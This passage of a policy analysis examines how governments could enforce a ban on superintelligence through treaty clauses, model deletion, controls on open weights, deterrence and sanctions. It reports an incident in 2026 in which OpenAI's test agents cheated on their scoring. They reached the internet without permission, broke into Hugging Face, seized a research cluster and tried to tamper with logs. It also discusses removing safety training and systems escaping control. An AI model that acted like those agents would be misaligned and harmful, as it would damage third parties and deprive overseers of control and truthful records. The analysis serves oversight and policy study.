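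Official reviews were more critical. In 2001 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that many of the centre's scientists worked on its projects only part time and that the State Department did not monitor what they did the rest of the time, so some could have continued working on weapons. In 2007 the same office examined a similar programme at the Department of Energy. More than half of the about 6,450 scientists in the projects it sampled claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. Officials at some institutes said the money helped them recruit younger scientists, although the programme was meant to support people who had already worked on weapons.

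The programmes also could not reach everyone. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that a foreign expert had helped Iran with explosives technology useful for a nuclear bomb. Press reports identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked for decades at a Soviet nuclear weapons centre. He denied helping with weapons. Russia left the science centre in 2015, and its headquarters moved to Kazakhstan.

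AI researchers would cost far more to employ than unpaid Soviet physicists. The leading companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, who would cost $5 billion a year at $1 million each. That is at most a few per cent of the hundreds of billions of dollars that AI companies are investing, according to the sponsors' press release, republished by the Orlando Advocate. Governments could pay the researchers to work on medical AI or on ways to control existing systems. Research on control would need careful supervision, because it can also make AI more capable.

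Some of them might stop for much less. The Los Angeles Times reports that several employees of AI companies have endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill, including Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks the present course will most likely end in catastrophe. Others believe that superintelligence will end disease and poverty, and a government salary is unlikely to change their minds. A hostile state could also outbid any offer for the few people it needed most. Prison sentences would still be necessary for both groups, but a fund for everyone else would leave the police with far fewer people to watch.

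## What would happen to unaligned systems

Imprisoning a developer would not shut down the system. The proposals address the system itself in a few scattered clauses, and how much those could achieve depends mainly on where the system is. Officials can stop a training run by cutting the power. They can seize a finished model from its developer, although they may not get every copy. They can do much less once the weights are public. If a system copied itself from computer to computer, officials might be left with only options that would do enormous damage.

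### The legal test

No accepted test shows whether a system is unaligned, so none of the drafts requires a court or an inspector to decide that. MIRI's treaty restricts systems mostly by training compute. The American bill restricts them by what they can do and, through its list of precursor traits, by some of what they have done. Either approach could prohibit a harmless model and miss an unaligned one that was small or not very capable.

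A system's conduct, which seems the most direct evidence of whether it is aligned, depends heavily on the setting. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company built a test of how readily a model attacks the computers around it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. A regulator who tested only the customer version might have approved a model that was dangerous in the laboratory. Individual agents also differed. Some refused to take part in the break-in and called it unethical in their written reasoning, while others carried on.

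Even a good test would produce many false alarms if unaligned systems were rare. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 models are unaligned, and that a test catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the others. It would flag 18 unaligned models and 49 safe ones, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged models would be safe. A regulator should therefore respond to a flag first with a step that it can undo.

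### Systems in training

A pause is the easiest step to undo. Under the draft treaty in If Anyone Builds It, a state that discovers a training run above the limit must report and halt it, and the run may resume only if the treaty's agency approves. For legal runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the agency can ask for copies of the model during training. If the agency finds "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can pause the run or a whole class of runs. For example, if one developer's method produced a model that deceived its testers, the agency could stop everyone else from using that method.

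Operators could carry out such an order within minutes. However, developers save copies of the weights throughout training, so stopping a run leaves them with a partly trained model. If inspectors found a 10²⁵ FLOP run halfway through, the developer would already have a model trained with five times the legal amount of compute. The draft doesn't specify what should happen to that model.

A pause has no deadline and lasts until the agency considers the run safe. Under the draft, states may appeal if the agency takes too long to approve a run, but they have no express right to appeal against a pause. Companies have no right of appeal at all. A short pause would be cheap for the runs that would still be legal, since 1,000 idle H100s cost $48,000 a day at about $2 an hour per chip.

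### Finished systems held by their makers

The American bill would go further than MIRI's treaty in dealing with AI systems that have already been built. According to Sanders and Casar, its new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. MIRI's treaty has no clause on deleting model weights, but its council could make a state give up AI hardware, which is easier to verify than deletion.

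The British bill would prohibit operating a superintelligence, so a maker could not legally keep one running, but the prohibition would not itself give officials the power to seize or delete it. British courts can already confiscate property that a convicted offender used in a crime, which would probably include the servers, but the trial might end years after the danger arose. Officials would need an order they could get within hours.

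Removing a capability from a model is difficult. Developers can train a model to refuse to hack, but the skill usually remains in the weights, and researchers have often recovered supposedly erased knowledge with a little further training. The skill also has good uses. Since July, OpenAI has used its own models to search its systems for weaknesses, which requires the same skill.

American regulators have made companies delete AI models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to delete facial recognition models trained on pictures from users it had misled. The company had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, but a rival government would want much better proof that someone had deleted a superintelligence.

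Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training puts copies on many chips and saves many intermediate versions, and the developer is in the best position to smuggle one out. Even a government that had deleted every copy might be unable to convince anyone that it had. Barnett recommends that, at a minimum, inspectors monitor what the developer's chips run afterwards and watch for weights leaving the site, though a copy may have left before the inspectors arrived.

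Governments have had similar trouble with smallpox. After they eradicated the disease, they agreed to keep the virus in only two laboratories, one American and one Russian. They have put off destroying those stocks since the 1990s, partly because some scientists still want them for research. In 2014 a government scientist found six forgotten vials in a storeroom near Washington, and two of them contained live virus.

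### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, is the best available test of these powers. OpenAI, which published a technical report on it in August 2026, had been measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, also took part. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere.

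| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message for other agents on a shared server | None known |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the server | Traced an alert to the test and let it continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server | Took it offline and revoked the agents' access |
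| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | Had resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | None known |
| 19–20 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |
| 23–29 July | No further activity reported | Locked away the weights and shut down the remaining versions |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, and gained nothing from it. Most of them already had the answers they needed through cheating, but they had read that the scorer also checked how an agent had found its answer, which OpenAI's version did not do.

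Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on its network, and a day later its staff connected that activity to the attack. By then the agents had been back on the internet for 12 days, and about eight weeks had passed since the internal team first noticed them there. OpenAI took another nine days to shut down every version of the research model.

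Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says that its current monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved those monitors with hindsight and had not been running them on these tests.

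Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so only OpenAI has explained why nobody acted on the warnings in May and June. For the week in July, Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, counts about 1,200 agents on the message board and reports that agents tried to tamper with logs.

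MIRI's treaty would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by banning the research model, which almost certainly took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If someone had built the model anyway, the treaty would have been less useful. The agency could pause training runs, but the agents attacked while OpenAI was testing them. The treaty's dispute procedure gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, but on 11 July the agents went from stealing credentials from Hugging Face's servers to running their own code there within a day.

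Under the American bill, the new agency could have supervised the removal of the model's hacking ability, since the sponsors list unauthorised cyberattacks among the dangerous capabilities. It probably could not have ordered the model's destruction, because a model that is skilled at hacking is not necessarily a superintelligence. The bill's clause on evading shutdown would not have helped, because the agents did not need that ability to do their damage, and OpenAI stopped them by ending the runs. Common Dreams reports that two other members of the House introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on the same day as the Sanders-Casar bill. That act would produce only voluntary guidelines for deploying agents safely, and OpenAI hadn't deployed this model.

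None of these powers would have helped until somebody recognised the danger. On 27 June OpenAI's own staff traced an alert to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. A regulator that relied on the company's reports would probably have heard the same thing. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI's staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and the company wants shutdown to become automatic eventually. A law imposing this 30-minute rule on every developer would probably have done more good last summer than a power to destroy models.

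### Evidence, appeals and compensation

OpenAI moved the research model's weights into restricted storage and removed the other copies it could find. A law could similarly require sealing a suspect system before deciding whether to delete it.

Investigators need the system because its logs may be incomplete or the system may have altered them. OpenAI wiped the message board when it rebuilt the shared server in early July, before the people in charge of the response understood what the board was, though it had kept the old server's storage. After incidents like this, METR wants independent researchers to find out whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedy would work. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If the regulator had already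 deleted the weights, nobody could rerun the model to test an explanation.

Someone could steal a sealed copy. To reduce that risk, a regulator could encrypt it and split the key with a court, so that neither could open it alone. Even an encrypted copy of a superintelligence might be too risky to keep, and the regulator might have to destroy the evidence.

Sealing a system would also make appeals more useful. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors destroy rotten food before giving the owner a hearing. The owner could sue for damages later if the food had been sound. A company could likewise sue over a deleted model, but damages would not restore a model that had taken months to train. The government could reasonably seal a system before a hearing, but it should hold a hearing before deleting the system unless keeping it is too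 dangerous.

The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use, and MIRI's notes suggest buying AI chips on that basis. The government might owe nothing for a dangerous model, though. In 1928 the Supreme Court let Virginia make landowners cut down cedar trees that carried a disease harmful to nearby apple orchards, without paying them for the value of the trees. Paying nothing seems fair if the model really is dangerous. If officials turn out to be wrong, the government should pay, partly because developers will be slower to report a possible danger if they expect to lose everything over a false alarm.

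### Models with public weights

Nobody can take back a model after thousands of people have downloaded it. In 2013 the US State Department made a Texas group take down its plans for a 3D-printed gun, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days, and copies stayed up on other sites.

MIRI's drafters estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and they consider it infeasible to stop people from using those with public weights. Their draft treaty instead forbids further training of older models in any run that uses more than 10²³ FLOP, about a thirtieth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with public weights.

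This limit would stop a company from using an old model as the starting point for a much stronger one, but it would not stop anyone from removing a model's safeguards, which takes very little computing. For example, training a model with 70 billion weights on ten million word fragments takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a twenty-thousandth of the limit. Eight H100s could do it in about 18 minutes at half their peak speed. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a Llama model of that size for less than $200.

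Larger violations would also be possible on unmonitored hardware. Sixteen H100s would reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days at full speed, or about five months at half speed. Together they have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model of about a terabyte. People could get around the revised agreement's memory limit by using a compressed version of the model.

If a public model turned out to be catastrophically dangerous, governments would have to find and monitor even small groups of chips. Barnett thinks this might be too difficult to do. If only a few people had the weights, governments might be able to stop the weights from spreading further, though they could not be sure they had succeeded.

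Once a model's weights are published, a government has little control over it. The American bill would ban distributing advanced systems. MIRI's draft has no rule against publishing the weights of new models that developers train within the limits. It should probably require the agency to test these models before publication, since a later order to withdraw one would have almost no effect.

### Existing models that do AI research

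MIRI's draft would let people keep running models built before the ban. One reason it gives is that, as of August 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough to "substantially advance the creation of superintelligence" through their own work. If they were capable enough, they could work out how to build better models with less compute, and a ban on training new models could fail without anyone breaking the training limit.

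The Hugging Face incident makes that judgement look doubtful for the most capable models. Over several days, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, divided up the work and built on one another's results without human direction. Greenblatt describes this as research and development, and AI researchers need many of the same skills.

Hacking is easier to automate than most research because an agent quickly learns whether it has broken in, while testing a new training method may require a large run. The agents were persistent and technically skilled, but they chose a terrible problem and spent days trying to satisfy a check that didn't exist.

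Barnett, writing in 2026, still considers existing systems safe enough to run under a ban. But he warns that companies are racing to automate AI research, and he would treat any model capable of automating it as catastrophically dangerous, even if the model could not hurt anyone directly. Such a model could help build another that could cause direct harm. The exemption for older models therefore becomes riskier the later a ban begins. It also gives developers a reason to finish their strongest models just before the deadline.

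Training limits do not stop an old model from improving either. MIRI's definition of restricted methods leaves out prompting (changing a model's instructions without changing its weights), though MIRI acknowledges that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better. OpenAI found that agents using exceptionally large amounts of reasoning were the main cause of the July incident. An owner can get more reasoning from a model by running it for longer.

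Someone who told an old model to invent a better training method would still be breaking MIRI's ban on research, but would be hard to catch. Inspectors could watch for such work in large data centres, as AI companies already watch for users who want help with biological weapons. But MIRI doesn't know how reliable this monitoring is, and warns that it might become impossible as models improve.

A safer exemption would cover only models that scored below a set limit on a test of their ability to do AI research. Stronger models that companies still held could run in monitored data centres, where inspectors could check for forbidden work. It would be too late to confine stronger models whose weights were already public.

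### Systems outside anyone's control

The worst case is a system that can obtain its own computing power, copy its weights to new servers and adapt when people try to shut it down. The agents in July did not get that far. They used other organisations' computers as staging posts, but the models ran on OpenAI's chips.

Governments already have some legal power to remove unwanted software from other people's computers. In April 2021 a judge let the FBI delete tools that hackers had left on hundreds of American machines, without telling the owners first. To remove an unaligned system this way, the FBI would have to find copies faster than the system made new ones, and it would need other governments' help to delete copies abroad.

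A large model would be harder to hide than an ordinary computer virus because it needs several advanced chips to run. Officials could use MIRI's register of chips to locate most of them, and could switch off the declared clusters while they searched for the rest. The shutdown would interrupt hospitals, banks and anyone else who relied on AI, but it would be less destructive than the alternatives. It might still fail if the system had reached smuggled chips or a country outside the treaty, or had built a smaller version of itself.

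Barnett cites a 2025 report by Michael Vermeer for RAND, an American research organisation, which explores two more extreme measures, disabling electronics on the ground with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and trying to shut down the global internet. Barnett doubts that even these would be enough, partly because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

The usual way to produce an electromagnetic pulse over a large area is to explode a nuclear weapon in space. In 1962 an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. A pulse strong enough to stop data centres could also damage power grids, water pumps and hospitals across a continent, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosion for the start of a war. To justify these risks, a government would have to be nearly certain that the unaligned system was about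 to do something worse.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent but very hard to organise. Egypt's government cut off almost all of the country's access for about five days in 2011 by giving orders to a handful of providers. The global internet has more than 70,000 separately run networks, and nobody has authority over all of them. A shutdown would also cut off many of the people trying to find the system. Copies already running would keep running, and could spread again when the connections came back.

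## Steps against a state that breaks the ban

Police and regulators can act against a developer only if their own government wants them to. If the government runs the forbidden project, or protects the people who do, other states have to decide how to respond. Of the current proposals, only MIRI's two texts give a detailed procedure for this. In both, Article XI describes a process for settling disputes, and Article XII permits sabotage or military action as a last resort.

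### Complaints and the council

Under the draft treaty in If Anyone Builds It, any member that suspects another of breaking the rules can send a complaint to the accused state, the head of the treaty's agency and the council. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation. MIRI's drafters halved that because software develops quickly, and they think even five days may be too long.

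If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the complaining state can ask the council for help. The council can hold closed technical meetings, approve a challenge inspection, or have the agency's staff gather documents. If it finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, require the violating state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions under Article XII.

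The first two steps are orders, and the last two are only requests. But the agency has no army or customs service to enforce its orders, so if a state ignored an order to surrender its chips, the result would depend on what other members chose to do.

The 15-member council must seek consensus for 24 hours before it votes. Ten members make a quorum, and most decisions need only a majority of those present and voting, so six governments could find a country in violation. A challenge inspection seems to need eight votes, a majority of the whole council. The accused state may vote if it has a seat.

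Scher and colleagues kept Article XI almost unchanged in their revised agreement, but that agreement's council, whose members are the United States and China, must act by consensus. If Brazil complained about an American data centre, it would be entitled to an explanation within five days, but any further action would need the United States to agree. The consensus rule covers "proactive" decisions, a term the agreement doesn't define. A lawyer might argue that the rule doesn't cover a finding of violation, because such a finding reacts to another state's conduct, but a majority on a two-member council would still require both votes.

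### A suspected data centre, day by day

Suppose a satellite detects unexplained heat from a warehouse in a member state that has declared no chips there. Another member can complain first or immediately ask for a challenge inspection under Article X. The table shows both routes if everyone uses all the time the earlier draft allows. The inspectors' two days are an assumption, because the draft gives them no deadline.

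| Step | Complaint first | Inspection first |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint or request | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Accused state acknowledges the complaint | 36 hours | Not needed |
| Accused state explains itself | Day 5 | Not needed |
| Council votes on an inspection | Day 6 | Day 1 |
| Accused state must open the site | Day 7 | Day 2 |
| Inspectors report | Day 9 | Day 4 |
| Council votes on a violation | Day 10 | Day 5 |

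Now suppose the warehouse holds 1,000 H100s running at half their full speed, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP began on them two weeks before anyone complained. Such a run takes about 23 days, so it would finish on day 9. The council would vote a day later, when someone might already have copied the weights onto a portable drive. If the complaining state had asked for an inspection immediately, the council would have voted four days before the run finished.

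Neither route is fast enough for a site with 10,000 chips, which could finish the same run in 56 hours. Even if the run began on the day of the complaint, it would end a few hours after the inspectors gained the right to enter, and well before the state had to give an explanation.

Losing this race would not in itself be a catastrophe, because a superintelligence would probably need a much larger training run. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 100,000 chips at half speed nearly eight months. A state that discovered the project after two months could have a ruling ten days later, leaving more than five months for sanctions and negotiation.

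But a council can vote this quickly only if its members already mostly agree. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran more than four years later, in December 2006, after many inspections and a long argument about the findings.

The draft also gives nobody the power to order a suspected site to shut down before the council has found a violation, although the agency can pause a training run that a state has declared. A temporary shutdown order during the investigation would fill that gap. Ten idle days for 1,000 H100s would cost an innocent owner about $480,000, which the agency could refund. If the site kept giving off heat after the order, the case against the state would be much clearer.

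### The text of Protective Actions

A member may take a Protective Action without the council's permission, but Article XII requires credible evidence that a state or other group is trying, or is about to try, to build or deploy superintelligence in breach of the treaty. The target doesn't have to be a member. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the member taking it should normally try milder measures first, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It may then sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips, or destroy the hardware and the facilities that support it.

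The draft doesn't define "credible evidence", but its presumption about the aim of any unauthorised training run above the limits makes an accusation much easier to support. Evidence of a run twice the legal size would meet the first condition even if the model was meant to forecast the weather. Evidence of undeclared chips alone might not, since the presumption covers training but not ownership of chips. The attacker would still have to show that destroying a weather model was necessary and proportionate, but not until after the attack.

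Several rules limit what the attacker may do:

- It must minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".
- It may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime or extracting resources. Permanent occupation is forbidden, though the draft doesn't mention temporary occupation.
- It must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may wait until security permits, so a saboteur could keep quiet while the target's engineers looked for a fault.
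- It must stop when the agency certifies that the forbidden work has ended, when the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the chips, or when the attacker itself decides that the threat has passed.

The council reviews each action afterwards. If it decides that an attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can use the same measures against the attacker as against any other violator.

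Members also promise not to treat a properly limited action as a provocation or an act of aggression, and not to retaliate. This is probably the hardest promise in the treaty to believe, because a government whose data centre had burned down, perhaps with staff inside, would face enormous pressure at home to retaliate despite the treaty.

The revised agreement repeats nearly all of this, but the review is weaker. Under the earlier draft, the council reports on each action to a conference of all the members. The revised agreement has no such conference, so the United States and China would review their own and each other's attacks by consensus.

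Most arms control treaties leave the threat of force unstated. MIRI's drafters included it because they think a clear threat deters better and written limits make abuse harder. They concede that no treaty can prevent a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security. Article XII would therefore partly regulate attacks that might happen anyway.

The duty to try milder measures first does not apply in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and the attacker decides whether this exception applies. About 2,300 H100s at half speed could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in the ten days that the full dispute procedure takes. If finishing such a run counts as an emergency, almost any large undeclared data centre would qualify, and attackers would rarely have to try milder measures first. If only a run of 10²⁷ FLOP counts, even a site with 100,000 chips would need months to finish one,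 which would allow time for diplomacy if someone found the site early.

The attacker would rarely know when the run had started, and would be tempted to assume the worst. The drafters could reduce this temptation by defining an emergency in numbers. For example, they could require credible evidence that a run of a specified size would finish before the council could vote. They could also require the attacker to notify the council first, even if only an hour before the attack.

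### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that states can restrain one another without a treaty. They call their model Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

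If the United States started a project to build superintelligence and lost control of the system, China might perish along with everyone else. If the United States kept control, it could use the system to dominate China. Either way, the Chinese government would have a strong reason to stop the project, and it could do so because data centres are easy to damage. American leaders can foresee this, so they should expect to lose their investment and therefore decide not to start.

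Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe responses. The first is espionage, such as reading a developer's internal messages. The second is covert sabotage, in which a state steals the weights, corrupts the training or makes chips fail more often. The third is open cyberattacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them, and the fourth is physical attacks on the same targets. In the last, a state attacks many data centres at once or threatens targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

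The threat works only if data centres remain vulnerable. Burying one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could cost several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could also get into the site during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues still want states to agree not to build underground data centres, just as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other's missiles.

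*Superintelligence Strategy* dismisses a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the very abilities it would forbid, and because states will break any treaty that lacks inspections and the threat of force. MIRI's treaty has both, so the two plans have a lot in common. The main difference is that MAIM, the paper's plan, sets no fixed limit on training. States could go on developing AI until a rival felt threatened, and the standoff is not meant to last for decades.

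Critics have made three main objections. One is that states may be unable to tell how close their rivals are to superintelligence, as the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025. They could then miss a breakthrough until it is too late to act, or attack over one that never happened. Hendrycks and colleagues expect spying to be easy, since a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would expose most companies' projects. They also suggest that AI inspectors could examine a rival's code and report only whether it was creating a dangerous new model.

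That may well have been true of AI companies in 2025, but it is less likely of a military laboratory, because its staff presumably wouldn't discuss their work on Slack. Even the developer may not know what its systems are doing, as OpenAI discovered in July.

David Abecassis, who helped to write MIRI's revised agreement, has objected that MAIM's red lines are unclear. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to sabotage "destabilizing" projects, but they don't define the term in a measurable way. The clearest candidate for a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. But companies are automating their research gradually, so there may be no clear point at which a rival could say they had gone too far. Hendrycks and colleagues reply to this kind of worry by urging states to explain their ladder of responses in advance, but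 a state could know those responses and still not know what would trigger them.

The most serious objection is that MAIM could start a war. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence soon after the paper appeared. A state can wait under mutual assured destruction because its submarines could still retaliate after an attack, but waiting might be fatal under MAIM, since a rival with a working superintelligence could take away any means of responding. Each side therefore has a reason to strike early and on weak evidence.

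To lower this risk, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states develop better cyberweapons so that they do not need missiles, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later replied to the critics that deterrence is still the best option available.

Cyberattacks would be safer than missiles, but covert sabotage is a poor deterrent. Training runs often fail for innocent reasons, so sabotage is easy to hide. If the target state blames bad luck, it will fix the apparent fault and try again. The sabotage then delays the project without convincing the state that such projects are hopeless.

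MAIM's one great advantage over a treaty is that no state has to sign it. But it would work much better with a measurable limit and regular inspections, which states would probably have to negotiate.

### Threats against strong and weak states

Both MAIM and MIRI's treaty depend on the target believing the threats made against it. Threats are hardest to make believable against a country that has nuclear weapons and a veto in the UN Security Council, as all five permanent members do.

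Permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto UN sanctions against themselves, although other states can still impose their own. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and restricted much of its trade. Russia continued the war, and its economy shrank by little more than 1 per cent that year and grew in each of the next two, partly because China and India bought its oil. China would be harder to isolate, because its economy is many times larger than Russia's. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory stop supplying the United States with chip-making machines and advanced chips, but Taiwan relies on the United States for defence.

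Force is possible but very dangerous. Suppose an attack on a nuclear power's data centre would certainly succeed but carried a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war, and a leader considered nuclear war half as bad as human extinction. The attack would then be as bad as a 5 per cent chance of extinction, so the leader would attack only if they thought the project had a greater than 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. The violator has to guess how dangerous other leaders think the project is. A government that breaks the ban because it thinks the danger is small may well assume that other governments privately agree.

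*If Anyone Builds It* argues that if the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all sincerely believed that their own survival was at stake, and made it clear that they would defend themselves, even a leader who disagreed would probably not want to test them. This is persuasive when the violator is a small country facing all the great powers together, but less so when it is one of those powers, because the coalition would have lost a leading member and the remaining members would face a nuclear arsenal.

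Covert sabotage is probably the most believable threat against a nuclear power. The great powers already break into one another's networks regularly without going to war.

A small state that imports its chips is in a much weaker position. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) guesses that about three factories make the central part of nearly all AI chips. If the countries that control those factories joined the treaty, they could refuse to supply anyone outside it, as MIRI intends in its texts.

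The Montreal Protocol works in a similar way. Its members agreed not to trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside it, which helped persuade South Korea to join. But that industry was cheap to restrict. Scher puts the market for the chemicals at around $10 billion at the time, while investors valued Nvidia alone at about $4 trillion in 2025. The figures measure different things, but they suggest how much more a country might think it was giving up under a ban on advanced AI.

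An embargo prevents a state from getting more chips, but does little about those it already has. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, faulty chips or chip memory interrupted the work around 200 times in 54 days. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost only about 8 per cent of its chips in a year. A state that had stockpiled 100,000 chips before the embargo could therefore ignore it for a long time, while a state with 1,000 would need more chips unless training became vastly more efficient.

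### North Korea

North Korea is the clearest case of a state that joined an arms control treaty, cheated, left and came under sanctions.

| Date | What North Korea did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty | None needed |
| 1992 | Let inspectors in | Inspectors found signs of undeclared plutonium |
| March 1993 | Gave notice that it would leave | Security Council asked it to reconsider |
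| June 1993 | Suspended its notice a day before it took effect | United States continued talks |
| October 1994 | Agreed to freeze its plutonium programme | United States promised fuel oil and two civilian reactors |
| December 2002 to January 2003 | Expelled the inspectors and left the treaty | Security Council imposed no sanctions |
| October 2006 | Tested a nuclear bomb | Security Council banned trade in heavy weapons, nuclear goods and luxuries |
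| 2009 to 2017 | Tested five more bombs | Security Council banned exports such as coal and textiles, and limited oil imports |
| 2022 | Tested long-range missiles | Russia and China vetoed further sanctions |

The International Atomic Energy Agency found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement in April 1993, but the UN did not impose sanctions until 13 years later, when the country already had a bomb. The sanctions became severe only in 2016 and 2017. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's exports fell by about 86 per cent in 2018. Yet the government kept its weapons, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that it had about 50 warheads.

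Sanctions failed partly because North Korea's leaders were willing to let their people suffer the effects. China and Russia also helped them. China accounts for the great majority of North Korea's official trade and does not want its neighbour to collapse. By 2024 Russia was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, and that year it vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that had monitored the sanctions. North Korea also found money elsewhere. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency in February 2025.

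The 1994 agreement probably achieved more than the sanctions did. It stopped plutonium production at North Korea's main nuclear site for about eight years, although the government secretly worked on enriching uranium during that time. In return, North Korea received fuel oil and a promise of two reactors that nobody finished. An AI ban would need similar inducements. Scher and colleagues suggest offering reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, but their text is far more specific about punishments.

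A superintelligence project would be more exposed to an embargo than North Korea's nuclear program was, because North Korea mined its own uranium and built its own reactor but could not make advanced AI chips. Other countries have lived with North Korea's bomb for 20 years, and If Anyone Builds It notes that North Korea's leaders have not used it because they know that nobody wins a nuclear war. But sanctions that began only after a state had built a superintelligence would be useless.

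Even successful sanctions tend to be slow. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in 2015, nearly nine years after the first UN sanctions, and the United States abandoned the deal in 2018. States enforcing a ban on superintelligence could use sanctions to persuade another state to join, or to punish one for hoarding chips. But sanctions would almost certainly take too long to stop a large training run that was already under way.

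### Leaving the treaty

North Korea used a clause that lets a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. MIRI's texts let a state leave on the same grounds, again by its own judgment, but require 12 months' notice. During that year the state must place its large clusters and chip-making machines under approved control or make them permanently unusable, and help inspectors confirm that it can no longer build a dangerous system. After it leaves, other states may still take Protective Actions against it.

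MIRI's drafters admit that these conditions go beyond any precedent they could readily find. A state that was leaving to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to give up its chips first. The conditions would mainly help other states judge a departing state's intentions, because keeping the chips would be a clear warning. A state that left and did give up its chips would pose little danger.

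The clause sets no deadline within the year for surrendering the chips, so a state with 100,000 chips could keep them for 11 months, which is more than enough time for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Inspectors should notice the run, but a departing state could expel them, as North Korea did. The treaty could instead require the state to switch off its chips within days of giving notice.

Second, a state might use its notice period twice. When North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, it claimed that it owed only one more day's notice because it had already served the rest in 1993. MIRI's texts do not prevent this. A state could give notice, suspend it after 364 days in return for concessions, and then threaten for years to leave on one day's notice. An added sentence could require the full notice period to start again whenever a state suspends its notice.

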